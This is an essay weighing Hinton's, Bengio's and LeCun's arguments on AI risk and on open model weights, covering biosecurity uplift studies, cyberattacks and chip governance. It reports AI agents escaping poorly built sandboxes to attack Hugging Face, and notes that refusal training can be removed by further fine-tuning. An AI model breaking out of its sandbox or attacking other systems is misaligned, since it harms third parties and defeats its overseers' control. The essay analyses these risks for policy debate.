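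At the end of the month Tegmark wrote on X that snark and corporate lobbying alone could not refute the arguments of Hinton, Bengio and others. LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones lobbying, that they were trying to shape regulation in their own favour, and that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition by spreading fear. He said that if the campaign succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

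LeCun had reason to watch for this, since strict rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. But it doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio were worried. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton had left Google earlier that year to speak freely about the risks.

LeCun has since described the executives differently too. In October 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that warnings from Amodei and Altman were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He blamed much of the fear on effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk, which he called "super toxic". An executive who sincerely believes a frightening idea that hurts his business is not obviously using fear to protect it.

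In November 2023 Hinton complained on X that by considering the risk of an AI takeover minuscule, LeCun was giving a lot of weight to his own opinion and very little to the opinions of many equally qualified experts. LeCun replied that those experts' assumptions were wrong.

LeCun most often attacks the assumption that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, but the argument from instrumental goals doesn't need that assumption, so attacking it doesn't answer the argument. Like LeCun, Hinton gives little weight to other well-qualified experts, such as Mitchell and Andrew Ng, when he calls a 1% estimate of the risk silly. But an estimate of 10% leaves much more room for being wrong than a claim that the risk is negligible.

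### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio sees AI acting on its own in this way as the central threat. Hinton told the Guardian that a few years ago people would have considered it pure fantasy.

LeCun told Forlini that incidents like this were "totally preventable" and came from poor human oversight and bad design. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. OpenAI had meant to keep them in sandboxes, isolated environments that a program should not be able to leave, but these were "leaky and horribly designed". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

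LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped the agents. But if the agents were supposed to stay inside them, they were not doing exactly what OpenAI wanted when they got out and attacked another company. LeCun presumably means that they were pursuing the task they had been given. That is close to the mismatch Bengio described in 2023, in which a machine follows its instructions in a way its makers did not intend.

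The break-in fits the argument from instrumental goals, since attacking another company can help an agent finish a task. But it is far from an attempt to take over the world, and it doesn't show that agents would resist being switched off.

The incident also weakens LeCun's own case for safety. In 2023 he told The Hub that early systems would be "in the sandbox" while engineers gradually improved them. Three years later, one of the leading companies had failed to build a working sandbox. LeCun now says many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, "totally preventable" is not very reassuring, because the same labs will have to prevent the next incident, which will probably involve more capable agents. Still, he can fairly say that this failure was small enough to learn from, as he had predicted early failures would be.

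## Whether open models should be controlled like weapons

### Hinton's comparison

In May 2023 Hinton asked an audience in Cambridge how they felt about open-source nuclear weapons. According to CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he gave a public lecture there on 25 May, five days before the statement on extinction appeared.

Hinton made much the same joke on X around 1 November, after LeCun asked whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the AI that takes over in the Terminator films. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," Hinton answered, adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys. LeCun replied that "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities" and that he did not see the analogy's relevance, as Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too* reports.

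Hinton's joke was about LeCun's reasons for openness, though LeCun answered as if Hinton had called AI a weapon. If sharing something always made it safer, or if it were always enough for good people to have more of it than bad people, it would be safe to share working bombs. LeCun's reasons hold only for things that are not too dangerous to share, and the two men disagree about whether powerful models are too dangerous.

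Neither Hinton nor LeCun has changed his position much since. Balakrishnan and McIntyre report in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* that Hinton has called for a ban on open-sourcing big models. He said open-sourcing them is "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. LeCun repeated his reply in AsianFin's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb*.

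### LeCun's defence of open models

LeCun defended open AI models before the US Senate's intelligence committee on 19 September 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he said openness lets many more people test a model, find its weaknesses and fix them. He gave the example of the internet, most of which runs on software that anyone can inspect. He also thought it better to develop AI openly than "behind closed doors by a handful of companies", a worry he repeated the next month in his dispute with Tegmark over lobbying.

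He gave a cultural version of this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and doesn't want a few companies on the American west coast to build all of them. Open models let other countries make assistants that suit their own languages and values. But he had told the senators that openness would help America stay ahead, so that the most important models would "represent and share our values". The two arguments partly conflict, because a model that anyone can adapt to their own values won't reliably spread American ones.

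His last argument, made to TIME in 2023, was that open models had been available for several years without "massive use" for disinformation, cyberattacks or designing pathogens. He compared AI to the printing press, which also helped people spread lies but was well worth having.

Mark Warner, chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, said talk of democratising access reminded him of the social media companies, which had promised to work out the guardrails later and never did. LeCun answered that the models released so far were basic infrastructure and not particularly useful until somebody adapted them for a purpose. Another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, agreed that openness helps technology spread but doubted it was the best way to reduce harm from specific, powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's arrangement, in which outsiders can use a model through the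 company's servers under its rules. The exchange is in the committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

LeCun also told the senators that not every model "can or should be open sourced". His position is therefore more moderate than Hinton's joke implies, but his statement included no test for deciding which models to keep closed.

Meta stood to gain a good deal if LeCun was right. Its open models won over developers, attracted staff and put pressure on rivals, according to Perrigo in *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*. LeCun admitted to TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent", but said it also let him see the company's motives, which he said were not the ones people imagined. He has since left Meta and was still defending open models in 2026, which is fairly good evidence that he believes what he says. Belshaw (2026) transcribes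 the speech he gave that year at the United Nations in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

### What publishing the weights changes

Hinton's main argument is that few people with bad intentions can afford to train a leading model. He thinks this cost is the biggest barrier in their way, and that publishing the weights removes it.

A recent open model shows roughly how large this barrier is. In November 2026 the American company Reflection released Beam, which has about 501 billion weights. One stage of its training used 10,500 Nvidia chips for four weeks, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At one byte per weight, the finished model takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running it well takes expensive hardware, but a criminal can rent that by the hour.

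Anyone who has Beam's weights can also change them. Reflection trained Beam to turn down harmful requests, and it refused or redirected 88.9% of them in the company's tests. But a user can train it a little further on examples of complying with such requests, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost, until it mostly stops refusing. A company that keeps its weights private can close an abuser's account or fix a fault for everyone at once. Reflection can publish a safer version of Beam, but people who have the old one can keep using it.

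The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the material. The basic physics has been public for decades, but a builder needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and conspicuous plants can produce. The materials for making a pathogen are much easier to get. The hard part is the skilled laboratory work, but a pathogen that is made successfully then copies itself. Model weights are unusual because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place.

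Model weights can be copied, which makes them harder to contain than uranium. That doesn't make them as dangerous as a bomb, because a copied model doesn't come with the uranium needed for a nuclear weapon, or with a laboratory. How much harm it can do depends on what else the user needs. A model and a computer may be enough to break into a company's network, so misuse of open models should appear in cyberattacks well before it appears in biology.

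### Marginal risk

The useful measure of any one release is its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and older models. This risk can be large for society even when it is tiny for each user.

Suppose that 1,000 people try independently to make a dangerous pathogen, and that each has a 0.01% chance of success. These numbers are invented. If p is the chance for each attempt and n is the number of attempts, then:

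chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001 (0.01%) and n = 1,000, the chance that at least one person succeeds is about 10%. If an open model triples each person's chance to 0.03%, nearly all of them still fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 26%. The model's marginal risk is the extra 16 percentage points.

Better defences can cancel this increase. If companies that sell DNA check their orders and block two thirds of the attempts, about 333 remain, and the chance of a success falls back to about 10%. But more people might also try because a model can help them. With 3,000 attempts at 0.03% each, the chance of a success is about 59%, and the same checks would lower it only to 26%.

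LeCun's observation that open models have done little harm is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In the example, a few years without a disaster would be quite likely with or without the model. But Hinton's comparison with bombs doesn't establish how much a model increases the risk either, and without knowing that, nobody can say whether a particular release is reckless.

The answer also depends on what a developer compares its model with. Reflection compares Beam with other open models, and so rates the effect of its release as "Limited" for biological weapons. In one test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam got 61% of the questions right, the best of 13 open models. The typical expert scored below 31% on questions in their own field. But the second-best model, GLM-5.2, was already available and scored 60.7%, so Beam added almost nothing to what open models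 could already do.

That reasoning is sound for Beam. But if every developer uses it, open models can go from harmless to dangerous through many small releases, none of which looked risky. The first company to publish a much more capable model also has by far the most important decision to make.

### Whether models help novices with biology

A language model can contain more knowledge than an expert has and still be of little help to a novice doing lab work. Researchers have tested whether models help by giving some novices a language model and others only the internet.

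The best test of laboratory work so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus isn't known to cause disease. They received no protocol and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-seven of them could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

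Four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). People with models did somewhat better on individual steps. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, versus 55% of the others, although that difference could be due to chance. The models often got DNA sequences wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

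This supports LeCun, but less strongly than it seems from the headline numbers. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Their later analysis put the effect on the three central tasks at 1.3 times the success rate, with a plausible range from 0.7 to about 2.4. In the invented example above, an effect of 1.3 times would raise the chance of a success from 10% to 12%, and an effect of 2.4 times would raise it to about 21%.

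The results are very different for work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better when they worked alone.

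Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards. The leading models in their study were closed, and if safeguards on such models are that weak, publishing the weights removes less protection than Hinton assumes.

A larger Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covered attack planning. The researchers recruited 527 people with limited scientific training, including 139 for biology. Each played an attacker with a fixed budget, $7,500 in most scenarios. Some wrote a plan with a model, some without, and others wrote one without and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

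The model's help counted as real only if it improved some score by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans, and by more than chance would explain. It passed this test only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, and not for nuclear weapons. It helped least with biological weapons, out of the four types. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

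Amazon then retrained the model and updated the filter that screens its conversations, and the model no longer passed the threshold for radiological weapons. A developer that publishes its model's weights can also retrain the model, but users can undo the retraining and run the model without the filter. Keeping the weights private therefore probably reduces the one danger this study confirmed.

The need for laboratory skill was still a serious barrier in 2025, and it protects us better against complete beginners than against people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that users with basic university biology may benefit more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The barrier may also get lower. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents already match or exceed experts on computer tasks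 that matter for biosecurity, including one that involves a liquid-handling laboratory robot. People who can leave more of the manual work to robots will need less of the skill that Hong's novices lacked.

### Open models in cyberattacks

By late 2026, LeCun's claim that nobody had seen large-scale misuse no longer held for cyberattacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers ran automated hacking tools on "cheap, capable open models" or on closed models accessed through illegal resellers.

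The agency added that AI had made familiar attacks faster and cheaper but the attackers were not exploiting any new kind of weakness, and organisations that followed the usual advice were still fairly well protected. This is a real harm from open models, though far less serious than extinction, and the resellers show that keeping weights private wouldn't have prevented all of it.

Open models are also a test of LeCun's view that good AI will defeat bad AI. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," he told Billy Perrigo of TIME in early 2024, comparing the good systems to police and armies. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would not have if everyone could download the same AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere. When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI was. He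 may well have been right about that in 2024, but the danger he described makes guns an odd example to use in defence of making AI widely available.

So far the attackers seem to have the advantage. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the British agency, warned in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital's defensive agent could harm patients by shutting down the wrong server, while an attacker whose agent makes a mistake can try again. LeCun's police would therefore need permission to use their AI, as well as better AI than the criminals have.

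### What governments could control

LeCun wants governments to regulate products that use AI, but not research. According to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he told Wired that he didn't think it made sense to regulate research and development. He opposes licences for large models and new international agencies to oversee them, but in his Senate testimony he asked governments to agree on common standards and welcomed requirements for transparency and for testing models against attack.

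Product rules suit software with a narrow use but do little to prevent the misuse of open models. A criminal who downloads a model and removes its safeguards has no product for a regulator to approve. A regulator could have stepped in only before the developer published the weights, and LeCun would consider a rule at that stage a restriction on research.

Proposals based on nuclear control would apply when a model is released or earlier. The body that Altman and his colleagues suggested in May 2023 would inspect the most advanced systems, require audits and restrict how companies release them. They thought it could begin by tracking computing power and energy use. Such schemes would monitor advanced chips much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium.

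The International Atomic Energy Agency can track nuclear material because it is physical and inspectors can weigh it. Each country declares what it has, and inspectors check that the amount that went into a plant matches the amount that came out. Even small amounts matter, since the agency estimates that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb.

Inspectors could do something similar with chips. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a data centre with 10,500 of them uses too much electricity to hide easily. Inspectors could count the chips, check who owns them and ask what a long training run was for. They would have trouble confirming the answer, because a run that produces a dangerous model looks much like one that produces a harmless model. They would also have to keep lowering the amount of computing power that counts as suspicious, because developers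 keep finding ways to train more capable models with less of it.

After an open model is released, no inspector can tell how many copies of a 500-gigabyte file exist, or whether somebody has retrained one on rented machines in an ordinary data centre. A treaty could slow the training of more powerful models and delay their publication, but it couldn't take back copies people have already downloaded. Governments that want to keep a dangerous model out of circulation have to decide before its release, when they know least about what people will do with it.
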